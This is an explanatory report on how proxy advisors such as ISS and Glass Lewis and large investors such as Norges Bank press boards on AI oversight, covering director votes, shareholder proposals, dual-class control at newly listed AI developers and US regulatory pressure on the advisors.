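# Proxy advisors and large institutional investors on board oversight of AI

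## How shareholders' votes and advice reach a company's board

Managers run a listed company from day to day, and a board of directors supervises them. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets top managers' pay and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the board, and they can put resolutions to a vote or talk to directors and managers in private. Some investors now use these rights to press for board oversight of AI, meaning the directors' supervision of how a company develops and uses artificial intelligence. That includes which committee is responsible, what expertise it has and what information managers give it.

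Institutions hold most of the stock of large US companies. An asset owner, such as a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund, invests on behalf of its beneficiaries or a state. An asset manager invests other people's money for a fee and often votes their shares. The biggest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, mostly run index funds, which buy every company in a market index roughly in proportion to its size. An index fund cannot sell a company's shares just because its manager dislikes the board, so the manager can influence the board only by voting and by talking to the company.

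*The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimates that in 2017 the three firms together held an average of about 20% of each company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The firms cast closer to 25% of the votes in director elections, because many individual shareholders never vote.

Someone saving for retirement in an index fund therefore owns a tiny part of hundreds or thousands of companies, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes. Some managers now run "pass-through" programs, which let the fund's investors pick a voting policy for their portion of the shares. The large managers are also dividing their own voting staff. *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*, by the Skadden lawyers Breheny, Fox and colleagues, reports that BlackRock and State Street each have two teams with separate policies, and that Vanguard planned a split for 2026.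 Two teams at the same firm can now vote differently on the same item.

### What a proxy advisor sells

Few shareholders attend a company's annual meeting. Most who vote do so by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes. They base their decisions on the proxy statement, a document the company sends out some weeks before the meeting. A fund with thousands of holdings has tens of thousands of ballot items to vote on each year, mostly in spring. Proxy advisors sell services that help funds handle this workload. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

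An advisor's analysts read the proxy statement, write a report on the meeting and recommend a vote on each item. By default, they apply the firm's standard voting guidelines, called its benchmark policy. A client can instead choose a thematic policy, built around a concern such as sustainability, or pay for a custom policy that turns the client's own views into voting rules. The advisor also supplies software that collects the ballots from all the client's accounts, fills them in according to the chosen policy, submits them and keeps a record. The client can override any vote before the deadline, though some rarely do.

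Glass Lewis owns no shares and casts no votes of its own. It will drop its benchmark policy in 2027 and says most of its clients already use custom or thematic policies. ISS also has a business that sells governance advice to the companies whose ballots its analysts cover, which critics have long called a conflict of interest.

### How far a recommendation moves votes

Support for a director usually drops when ISS recommends voting against them, but not all of the drop is due to ISS. Many shareholders would vote against a director who had skipped a third of the board's meetings, for example, without anyone's advice.

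Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, studied how much advisors' recommendations influenced votes in uncontested director elections at large and mid-sized US companies in 2005 and 2006. They controlled for facts about the company and the director that investors care about in their own right, which considerably reduced the apparent influence of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). They estimated that an ISS recommendation shifted 6% to 10% of the votes. Glass Lewis was the only other advisor that seemed to influence votes.

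Controls of this kind can only account for what researchers can measure. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, avoided this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's rules. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined executive pay more closely if a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the median for its industry group. Companies just below the cutoff were more likely to receive a negative recommendation than companies just above it, though they were otherwise nearly alike. Malenko and Shen used the difference in votes at the cutoff to estimate that a negative recommendation reduced support in the advisory vote on executive pay by 25 percentage points.

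Their design is stronger, and the effect is large. But they measured it in pay votes at companies near the cutoff, when such votes were new to most American companies, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for an AI proposal in 2026.

Even a clean causal estimate of how advice affects votes combines different kinds of client. Some simply follow the advice, letting the software vote the advisor's benchmark policy unchanged. Others read the report, learn something and change their minds. For a client with a custom policy, the advisor derives its recommendation from the client's own rules, so a vote that matches it is not evidence of the advisor's influence. ISS also surveys investors before it revises its guidelines, so some of the agreement comes from shareholders influencing ISS. A headline such as "investors sided with ISS" could describe any of these cases.

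### Director elections

Most large companies in the United States put all or nearly all of their directors up for election every year. The board's nominating committee picks the candidates, normally one for each seat, and shareholders vote on each candidate individually. An investor unhappy with a board's oversight of AI can vote against the chair of the committee responsible for it, or against the chair of the board if no committee is responsible.

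The effect of a protest vote depends on the voting standard. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, uses plurality voting by default, which means the candidates with the most votes win. Shareholders can vote for a candidate or withhold their vote. When there is only one candidate per seat, a single vote in favour is enough to elect a director, even if shareholders withhold all the others.

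Under majority voting, which most of the largest companies have adopted, a candidate needs more votes for than against. The election is binding in that it settles who has won a new term, but it does not reliably remove a sitting director who loses. Under Delaware law, that director stays on as a "holdover" until a successor takes over or the director leaves. Companies with majority voting therefore usually require the loser to offer to resign, but the rest of the board may refuse the resignation.

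Directors who lose a contested election, in which a dissident investor runs rival candidates, do leave the board. The usual standard in these elections is plurality, so the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. Contested elections are expensive and rare. In an ordinary year, a vote against a director mainly expresses public displeasure with that person.

### Shareholder proposals

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder, not the board, places on the ballot. In the United States the route runs through Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. As the law firm Haynes Boone summarises it, the rule gives shareholders a process for getting proposals into the company's own proxy statement if they meet certain conditions, including a minimum holding. The SEC set that minimum low in 2020: $2,000 of stock is enough for someone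 who has held it for three years. (Regulators have since changed how the rule works in practice.)

The proponent submits a short text, such as a request that the board report on the risks of the company's AI systems. The board nearly always publishes a reply urging shareholders to vote against it, and shareholders then vote at the meeting. Most proposals are advisory, and proponents word them as requests, because state law gives the board the power to manage the company. A board can lawfully ignore a proposal that wins 80% of the vote, but investors and proxy advisors may hold this against directors at the next election.

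Many proposals never reach a vote. The company offers some of what the proponent wanted, and the proponent withdraws.

Public officials who oversee pension money are among those who regularly file shareholder proposals. In 2025 the offices of New York's state comptroller and Illinois's state treasurer each filed one at Tesla against the company's use of new Texas laws that let companies restrict shareholders' rights. The Illinois proposal would have required a two-thirds shareholder vote to ratify any limit on who may submit a resolution. Both proposals failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*.

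Texas allows companies to set strict limits of this kind. Haynes Boone describes the statute's ownership test as the lesser of $1 million of stock or a percentage of the shares, which an ordinary pension fund could meet. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing, sets out a much harder test. A shareholder making a proposal must hold at least 3% of the voting shares for six months before the meeting and throughout it, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% of the stock costs about $30 billion. SpaceX warns that the conditions may make proposals "in some cases impracticable", and it expects someone to challenge the statute in court eventually.

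### Engagement

Engagement is dialogue between investors and a company, by letter or meeting, meant to change what the company does or discloses. An investor might ask which committee reviews AI risks, or ask the company to publish its AI principles, a statement of the values that guide how it develops or uses AI. The company may agree, decline or not reply. The outcome does not bind the company unless it signs an agreement, and outsiders often learn of the outcome only if one side publishes it.

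Engagement has some force because investors can escalate when talks fail, by making a public statement, filing a shareholder proposal or voting against directors. For the largest holders in the United States, that threat has become harder to make. An investor with more than 5% of a company's stock must report the stake to the SEC, on a short form if the investment is passive and on a far more demanding long form if it is not. In 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed what counts as passive. A passive investor may still explain its views and how they inform its votes, Breheny and colleagues write, but it risks having to file the long form if it makes its support for a director conditional on the company adopting those views. Many of these investors have grown more cautious as a result. For example, an index fund manager can tell a board that it values AI expertise among directors, but it should avoid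 threatening to vote against the chair unless the company appoints an expert.

A company with a controlling founder can ignore engagement even more easily. Before SpaceX went public, a group of fund overseers wrote to object to its plan for two classes of shares, but SpaceX kept the structure. The overseers complained that Musk would have 79% of the control with 42% of the equity, and that "as a mathematical matter" he could lose the top jobs only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026).

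### Reading a vote when a founder has control

Dual-class stock gives insiders, usually founders, more votes per share than the public gets. It makes the published result of a vote a poor guide to what other shareholders think. Take an invented company whose insiders hold 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal on AI oversight. The proposal gets 20% of the total. Assume that every shareholder votes and that the insiders vote as a block. Then all the support came from the outsiders, who hold the other 40%:

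outside support = total support ÷ (1 − insiders' share of the votes) = 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

Half of the outside votes backed the proposal, but the result looks like a heavy defeat because outside shareholders held only 40% of the total vote.

The formula assumes that all votes are cast, so in practice it tends to understate outside support. If only 30 of the 40 outside votes are cast, the meeting counts 90 votes. Support of 20% is then 18 votes, or 60% of the outside votes cast. An analyst who knows the turnout should use the insiders' share of the votes cast (here two thirds) instead of their share of all votes.

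### Which AI developers the routes reach

All of this applies only to companies whose shares the public can buy. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are listed and give each share one vote, so a large enough group of outside investors can outvote management. Alphabet and Meta are also listed, but their founders hold most of the votes through shares that carry extra votes. Two more developers of advanced AI went public in 2026, both with voting structures closer to Meta's than to Microsoft's.

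SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February, listed in June. The Class A shares sold to the public carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board, and Musk's combined votes are enough to elect the remaining directors as well. SpaceX also planned to use the exemptions from some governance rules that Nasdaq grants to a "controlled company". If Musk has 79% of the votes, a proposal he opposes can get at most 21%, and a result of 10.5% would mean that half of the other votes supported it.

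Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in November. It priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, with trading on Nasdaq to begin on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported proceeds of $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's $75 billion.

Two shares with no economic value control Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the choice of the remaining directors. According to Anthropic's filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Amazon and Google, among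 the largest backers, mainly own a class of shares that carries no votes except where the law requires them.

The founders lose control of a vote if most of them cannot agree on how to cast their share. Those votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's majority decides. Otherwise the arithmetic above applies, with a ceiling of 49.9%. If the founders opposed a proposal and it won 30% of the total vote, about 60% of Class A votes would have been in favor. The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so support among other Class A shareholders would probably be higher.

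Large investors have fought such structures for years without much success. Lichtenberg notes that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Buyers have had little financial reason to refuse. The finance professor Jay Ritter looked at technology companies listed from 1980 onward and compared their returns over their first three years on the market with those of similar stocks. Companies with dual-class stock beat similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison does not establish that the structure caused the returns, because strong founders may be able to insist on dual-class stock.

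Index funds may also start with small positions in newly listed companies. Index providers commonly weight a company by the shares available for trading, and many add new listings only at scheduled revisions. Chief Investment Officer's *Closing the Representation Gap*, an opinion article of November 2026, points out that this can keep even a very large company's first-day index weight low. Until more of its stock comes onto the market, the institutions that dominate voting at other companies will own comparatively little of such a company.

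OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, remains private. It announced on June 8 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026, which he called "an ill-advised moment to go public" given worries about AI safety (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was still seeking up to $20 billion from private investors (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

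Until then, OpenAI has no public ballot for a proxy advisor to analyse, and no one can use Rule 14a-8 to file a proposal there. Its private investors have whatever rights they negotiated. A pension fund can ask Microsoft about OpenAI's safety practices, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and must hold an annual meeting for its own shareholders.

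## What Glass Lewis and ISS recommend on AI oversight

Glass Lewis has had written rules on AI since January 2025. ISS has no written AI rules for directors and would apply its general rule on failures of risk oversight. Neither firm opposes a director just because the board lacks an AI committee or an AI expert.

### Glass Lewis's rule for directors

Glass Lewis (2024) announced two AI policies for meetings after January 1, 2025. One covers U.S. director elections, and the other covers shareholder proposals worldwide.

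Glass Lewis's policy on directors says that companies that develop AI or use it in their operations should disclose the board's role in overseeing it and how directors keep themselves informed. Each company can decide whether to assign oversight to the full board, a committee or particular directors.

In practice, an analyst applying the policy goes through these steps:

1. Look for a material incident involving the company's use or management of AI. If there is none, generally make no recommendation on the basis of AI oversight or disclosure.
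2. If there is one, ask whether poor oversight or management of AI materially harmed shareholders.
3. If it did, find out which directors or committee had responsibility for AI. Review how they oversaw it, how the board responded and what the company disclosed.
4. If the board fell short, consider recommending against the responsible directors.

Glass Lewis keeps a good deal of discretion because it sets no dollar threshold for material harm and says only that it "may" oppose a director, even after a clear failure. The rule closely follows its existing one for cybersecurity, according to *Glass Lewis 2025 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2024), a summary of the changes by the law firm Cooley.

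A hypothetical online retailer uses AI to set prices and screen job applicants but doesn't disclose in its proxy statement who on the board oversees this. The retailer falls short of what Glass Lewis expects, but because nothing has gone wrong, the AI policy gives the analyst no reason to recommend voting against any director.

The other company, an insurer, has exemplary disclosure. Its risk committee reviews AI every quarter and its directors take regular training. Then a claims model wrongly rejects thousands of customers' claims, the insurer pays $500 million to settle, and its share price falls. The analyst has to work out whether poor oversight contributed. If the committee ordered independent tests and stopped using the model once errors appeared, Glass Lewis might well support every director. But if a regulator's report shows that managers warned the committee and it did nothing for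 a year, Glass Lewis would have grounds to oppose the committee's members, who are named in the insurer's disclosure.

Glass Lewis works only from public information, so after a failure at a company that discloses as little as the retailer, it would probably need a court, a regulator or a journalist to establish what the board knew.

### How Glass Lewis judges AI proposals

A shareholder proposal can bring AI oversight to a vote before any harm occurs. In its *2025 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* for such proposals, Glass Lewis says companies should disclose enough for shareholders to understand broadly how they use AI and whether they have considered the ethics of doing so. It judges AI proposals case by case, based on what they request, what the company and its peers disclose about their use and oversight of AI, and any lawsuits, fines or prominent controversies. It also looks for other signs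 that the company's handling of AI is a clear risk to shareholder value.

Glass Lewis generally thinks that directors and managers should make policy decisions, because they nearly always know more about the company's strategy and risks. However, it will support a shareholder proposal if the subject is clearly linked to the company's value or risks and the company has not dealt with it adequately. It also generally favours better disclosure of relevant risks where a company's disclosure is inadequate, and it opposes proposals that try to micromanage the company. A request for a report on AI oversight is therefore more likely to win its support than a demand to withdraw a product.

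This gives shareholders a way to press the silent retailer. If its competitors already explain how their boards oversee AI, Glass Lewis could support a proposal asking the retailer to do the same. Even a losing proposal might have some effect. According to Cooley, when a proposal wins more than about 30% of the vote but less than a majority, Glass Lewis expects the board to talk to shareholders and disclose how it responded.

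None of the main changes for 2026 listed in Cooley's *Glass Lewis Releases Benchmark Policy Updates* concerns AI, but two could help investors who file AI proposals. After the SEC changed how it handles companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, Glass Lewis adopted the general view that shareholders should get to vote on materially important matters. It also has more grounds to oppose the chair of the governance committee, or the whole committee, if a board restricts shareholder proposals without asking shareholders first. Lynn (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis Provides Update on Advisory Approach* that the firm planned only limited revisions for 2027, to take account of major regulatory and governance developments in 2026.

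### ISS's general rules

ISS's rule on risk oversight doesn't mention AI. In extraordinary circumstances, ISS will recommend voting against individual directors, a committee or the whole board because of a material failure of governance or risk oversight. Its examples include bribery, large or repeated fines from regulators, and major legal judgments or settlements against the company.

The insurer could fall under this rule because of its $500 million settlement, but the retailer again would not. Glass Lewis and ISS would therefore probably treat these companies similarly. The main difference is that Glass Lewis tells companies in advance what to disclose about AI oversight, while ISS offers no equivalent guidance.

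ISS may recommend against directors at some AI developers, such as Alphabet and Meta, for reasons unrelated to AI. Its policy treats share classes with unequal votes as a governance problem, and it can recommend against directors every year while the structure remains. Cooley's *ISS Releases 9 Benchmark Policy Updates for the US* explains that for 2026 ISS extended this policy beyond common stock to preferred stock with extra votes. In its 2026 survey, ISS asked whether it should recommend against directors only in the first year after a company adopts such a provision (Goltser and Descovich (2026), in *ISS Annual Policy Survey Signals 2027 Changes*).

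ISS judges AI proposals under its general approach to social and environmental proposals. It mainly considers whether a proposal is likely to protect or increase shareholder value. Analysts also consider whether the company has already responded adequately, how it compares with its industry, whether it faces significant controversies or litigation, and whether the request is too burdensome or prescriptive. If the proposal asks for more disclosure, they check what information shareholders can already get.

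These factors are close to Glass Lewis's, and ISS now applies them to more subjects. For 2026, ISS moved proposals on climate change, diversity, human rights and political contributions from general support to case-by-case review, according to Georgeson (2025), a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes. The change could matter for AI because some proponents present concerns about AI as human rights issues. A proponent who wants a report on a company's human rights policies, including how they apply to AI, might once have started with ISS's general support but now has to make the case at each company.

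ISS has since issued its policy changes for meetings from February 1, 2027, which Duman (2026) covers in *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order*. The survey that preceded the changes gives little reason to expect an AI rule for directors, because none of the questions that Goltser and Descovich list as relevant to US companies is about AI. Those questions cover matters such as directors' tenure, executive pay and disclosure of climate and nature risks.

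### What investors want from boards

ISS did ask about AI in its 2025 survey. It received answers from 165 investors, mostly asset managers, and 83 non-investors, mostly public companies, according to the law firm Weil. Dunshee (2025), in *ISS Policy Survey Results*, gives these figures for the AI questions:

| Question | Answer chosen | Investors | Non-investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies making significant use of AI assess its risks with a global framework? | Probably timely for most companies | 58% | 16% |
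| | Probably premature for most companies | 41% | 84% |
| Should companies disclose how the board oversees AI? | Only where AI plays a significant role in the business or strategy | 54% | 73% |
| | In all or most cases | 43% | 13% |
| Does disclosure show that the board understands AI? | Disclosure alone does not necessarily show this | 69% | 53% |
| Does the board need an AI expert or a dedicated committee? | Only where AI is central to the business or poses significant risks | 40% | 25% |
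| | Access to outside advisers is enough for most boards, unless AI is central or poses significant risks | 38% | 58% |

ISS's example frameworks were the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Both are voluntary, and disagreement over them is wider than on any other AI question in the table. Companies may be reluctant partly because they would have to do the work of applying a framework.

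Investors and non-investors are closer on expertise than they appear from the individual percentages. Both answers in the table separate companies where AI is central or risky from the rest, and 78% of investors and 83% of non-investors chose one of them. Few respondents wanted an AI expert on every board.

The survey is a rough guide to investors' views. Participation had fallen from 199 investors and 126 non-investors the year before. If all 165 investors answered the question about frameworks and were a random sample, the margin of error on the 58% would be about 7.5 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is greater because they were volunteers. A small asset manager's answer may also have counted as much as a very large one's. Even fewer took part in the next stage, when ISS asked for public comments on 19 proposed changes for 2026 and received 28 responses from 12 organisations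 (ISS Governance, 2025).

Glass Lewis also surveyed opinion before it wrote its AI policies. Its informal 2024 survey included many questions about AI, according to Cooley.

Companies are disclosing more of what investors want to know. ISS-Corporate, the part of ISS that sells advice to companies, found that a little under a third of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in their 2024 proxy statements, a share more than 80% higher than the year before. The figure covers only large US companies, and most investors in the survey would not take such a disclosure as proof that a board understands AI.

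### The case for acting before harm

When Glass Lewis or ISS opposes a director over AI, the damage has usually already happened, so their policies give limited help to investors who want to prevent failures. The next election may be most of a year away, and even a heavy vote against the director may not remove them.

Such a rule can still have some effect before a failure, since directors who expect blame have a reason to supervise managers more closely. But the threat is weak because the rule applies only if a failure becomes public and costs shareholders a material amount, and an outside analyst then connects it to the board.

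Glass Lewis's test also counts only harm to the company's own shareholders. If criminals used a company's AI model to break into hospitals' computers, and the company paid no fine and lost no customers, the hospitals' losses would not count. An index fund that owns shares in the AI company may also own shares in hospital companies and their insurers, so its investors could lose money on an incident that doesn't meet the test.

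The argument for restraint is that nobody has shown which board structure oversees AI best. A bank that buys a chatbot faces different problems from a company that trains advanced models, and asking every company for an AI committee could produce committees that do little. Advisors have particular reason for caution because clients may apply one policy to thousands of companies, which would spread a mistaken requirement quickly.

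This is a good argument against prescribing committees or experts, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure. In ISS's survey, 97% of investors and 86% of non-investors said companies should disclose board oversight of AI at least where AI plays a significant role. Glass Lewis already expects this disclosure. It could recommend voting against the responsible chair at a major AI developer that provides none, without telling the board how to organise itself. Companies might respond with empty statements, and an investor who wants disclosure may not want to oppose a director for omitting it. But a rule limited to companies where AI is central would let investors act earlier, with little burden on everyone else.

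### Glass Lewis's four perspectives

A single rule of this kind may soon matter less, because Glass Lewis plans to stop centring its research on one set of recommendations. On August 26, 2026 it sent clients a proposal for four "research perspectives", which Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026) summarises:

- **Business Fundamentals** is flexible about governance standards where the board and managers have a strong record of producing returns.
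- **Foundational Governance** treats core governance standards as essential to protecting long-term value.
- **Global Stewardship** adds close scrutiny of sustainability risks that are financially material.
- **Sustainability Focused** also covers risks that could become material over longer periods or across an investor's whole portfolio.

None of these descriptions mentions AI, so we can only infer how each would apply to it. An analyst using Business Fundamentals might give a successful AI company considerable latitude, even if it disclosed little about oversight. Sustainability Focused looks better suited to the hospital example, because it covers losses elsewhere in the portfolio and risks that are not yet material. Two clients could therefore receive opposite advice on the same director.

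Glass Lewis planned to consult clients from September 2026 and to launch the perspectives in September 2027. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework* confirms that the benchmark policy stays in place for the 2027 proxy season. The first spring season under the new system will therefore be 2028.

### Pressure from US governments

US state and federal officials are trying to reduce the advisors' influence. Since late 2025, the attorneys general of Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have sued ISS, alleging that it promoted sustainability goals over investors' returns. An executive order of December 2025 directed four federal agencies to examine proxy advisors (Morrison Foerster, *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny*, 2026). Missouri also sued ISS in November 2026 (Dickerson, *Hanaway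 sues ISS, claims it's secretly pushing ESG agenda*, 2026).

These suits are about sustainability, but the same accusation could apply to an AI recommendation based only on ethics. Both firms thus have legal as well as practical reasons to tie their AI recommendations to shareholder value.

The advisors challenged a Kansas law that they said put burdensome requirements on recommendations against management's wishes, and a federal judge blocked it, according to Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*.

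On August 5, 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a letter it had sent ISS in 1987. In the letter, the department said it had no current intention of using antitrust law to stop the new firm from operating, assuming that ISS would advise only on voting and corporate governance, not on companies' operations. The department now says that ISS's consulting for companies conflicts with that assumption, and that ISS and Glass Lewis together control more than 90% of the market. The withdrawal has little immediate effect. Morrison Foerster stresses that it is not an enforcement action or a finding that ISS broke the law, but it removes an obstacle to a future case. The department also said that voting on a proxy advisor's recommendation does not in itself raise competition concerns.

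The SEC's dispute with ISS involves clients more directly. SEC staff began examining ISS in March 2026 and, after seeing sample reports, asked for similar ones on all clients from July 2024 through February 2026, including clients' names and the votes cast for them. ISS replied that this was too burdensome and that it had no duty to "create" documents, according to ESG Today's *SEC Sues Proxy Advisor ISS for Client, Recommendation and Voting Data* (2026). The SEC issued a subpoena on July 21 and on September 4 asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to enforce it. The SEC (2026) said at the time that it had not concluded that anyone had violated securities law.

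The SEC says it wants ISS's client data to find out whether a political or policy aim drives ISS's advice at clients' expense (quoted in Insurance Journal, *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe*, 2026). Records of how ISS's recommendations compared with clients' votes could help answer that, but they would also identify investors that often oppose management. ISS calls the demand unconstitutional and says it covers millions of lines of voting data (ISS STOXX, *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information*, 2026). US mutual funds already publish their votes every year, so it is mainly other clients, such as some pension funds, that would lose privacy.

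At a hearing in late October, the judge appeared reluctant to block the subpoena despite ISS's fears of political retaliation, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*. By November 27, a court had issued an order on the client voting data, which Duman advised company boards to take into account. If ISS has to hand over everything the SEC requested, some clients may become more cautious about opposing directors over AI or any other issue.

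*Staying Alive* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) compared votes at S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026 and did not find that ISS had lost influence, though the lawsuits, the executive order and the adoption of AI voting tools by J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo might have reduced it.

The SEC has also given asset managers more freedom not to vote. Guidance issued on December 2, 2026 allows managers of index funds and other passive strategies to abstain, pass the decision to their clients or use "mirror voting", which means splitting their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). The next day, SEC chair Paul Atkins urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*).

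Mirror voting could work against that aim. Suppose index managers hold 25 of the 100 votes at a meeting, and clients who automatically follow ISS hold 10. If the index managers mirror everyone else, the other 75 votes decide the result, and the ISS followers' share of the deciding votes rises from 10% to about 13%.

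## What large investors expect of boards and how they vote on AI proposals

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, told companies what it expected of them on AI more than a year before Glass Lewis had an AI policy. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it is a shareholder almost everywhere but rarely a dominant one. According to its report *Responsible investment 2024*, Norges Bank Investment Management buys research from both ISS and Glass Lewis but makes every voting decision itself.

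### What Norges Bank asks of boards

The fund published its view on responsible AI in August 2023. Tangen, its chief executive, and Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer, wrote that they hold the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. They say directors must weigh the commercial case for a new technology against its risks, including risks to people outside the company. How much expertise directors need depends on the company's exposure and business model. A supermarket that uses AI to predict demand for milk needs much less than a company that trains advanced models. The fund places a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems.

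Boards should also oversee the company's AI policies. The fund wants these policies to follow international standards on human rights and business conduct, along with AI guidelines such as the OECD's principles. It also wants companies to adapt the policies to how they use AI and update them regularly.

The fund expects companies to be able to explain how their AI systems were designed, trained and tested, including systems they use but did not develop. This is demanding, because a bank that licenses a chatbot may know little about how the supplier trained it. The fund also expects companies to give auditors, regulators or other trusted third parties enough information to check a system and assess its risks. Companies should tell people when they are dealing with AI and offer a remedy to those it harms.

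The fund's most demanding requests concern risk management. It wants companies to evaluate the limits of their systems, work out what would happen if one failed, and add controls for AI that could pose particularly severe risks. It also wants independent verification and regular audits of both the AI systems and the company's processes for managing their risks. But it doesn't define a severe risk, list the controls or specify who should verify, so two companies could both claim to comply while doing very different things. The fund repeats the request for additional controls in its formal expectations, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests*, and adds that companies should guard against foreseeable misuse of their products.

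The fund also supports regulation, for financial reasons. It argues that clear safety standards and certainty about liability would help companies innovate safely and make markets more predictable. It asks companies, especially AI developers, to deal openly and constructively with regulators.

These expectations do not require an AI specialist on the board. Smith Ihenacho told Reuters in August 2024, in an interview carried by Cyprus Mail, that boards still had a lot of competence to build and should build it as a group. She said directors should know what the company's AI policy is, whether its uses of AI are high-risk and where customers encounter AI. Most investors in ISS's survey took a similar view on the need for experts.

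### From expectations to votes

The fund shared its view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. At the launch it planned to concentrate on healthcare, finance and large technology companies, according to The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023). Norges Bank Investment Management's *Thematic dialogues in 2024* lists dialogues on responsible AI under way by the end of 2024 with 15 technology and consumer companies and 11 healthcare companies, but no separate group for finance. In each dialogue the fund explained its view, asked how the company governs AI, and encouraged it to manage risks to people and society as well as to the business.

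This work is harder to follow after 2024. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*, published in February 2026, lists the number of company meetings in which the fund raised each topic. Capital management came up in 863 meetings, climate change in 422 and data privacy in 16, but AI is not listed as a separate topic. The fund said in 2023 that its view on AI was likely to evolve, but by July 2026 it had not noted any revision.

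When talks fail, the fund can vote against directors, file a shareholder proposal or sell its shares. In 2025 it opposed at least one director at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks, 28 of them over environmental failures and seven over social ones. Its figures don't show whether AI played a part in any of the seven social cases. The fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting, which gives other shareholders time to take notice. Because its stakes are so small, publishing early may matter as much as the votes.

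Norges Bank Investment Management's votes on shareholder proposals give a better idea of what it wants on AI. At Microsoft's December 2024 meeting, it supported one of three AI proposals, a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, reasoning that companies should account for material risks and the wider consequences of their products. It opposed a report on where Microsoft gets its AI training data because it saw no significant gap in how the company managed or reported the issue. It also opposed a report on the use of AI in oil and gas production, which it didn't consider a material risk. At the meeting, the fund also voted against re-electing Satya Nadella, but only because he is both chair and chief executive.

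The fund has since become more selective. It supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024 (IPE, 2026). Fewer proposals reached a ballot, but the fund's rate of support also fell, from 34% to 23%. The fund attributed this to weaker proposals, many of them misdirected or about immaterial issues.

### Which investors threaten directors

Legal & General, a large British asset manager, has published more concrete expectations of boards on AI than Norges Bank has. It expects companies to name the director or committee accountable for AI and to train the board on the company's own AI risks at least once a year, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief by the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action.

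BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had no AI rules in their voting policies as of February 2026. Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers mentioned AI in theirs. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street could presumably still oppose a director after an AI failure under their general rules on risk oversight, but boards can't check in advance what these three managers expect on AI. The SEC's narrower definition of a passive investor gives the three a reason not to add AI rules.

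The explicit threats to vote against directors come from smaller pension funds. The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System uses almost the same wording as Glass Lewis, so it too generally acts only after an incident has harmed shareholders. Vermont's pension commission applies a similar test and reviews directors case by case.

Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, goes further and will consider opposing the responsible director where a company falls short of Railpen's expectations and there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. The test doesn't require any loss to the company's own shareholders, so it could cover the earlier example of hospitals hacked with a company's AI model, which Glass Lewis's test leaves out.

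### AI proposals at US companies

An investor that won't threaten to vote against a director can still support a shareholder proposal. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* presents a review by ISS, which included proposals that didn't mention AI if they went to companies for which AI is a substantial part of the business. Most of the proposals concerned social issues, including child safety, misinformation, targeted advertising, surveillance and the effects on workers. Each year a few asked about board oversight, and others about the energy and water that data centres use.

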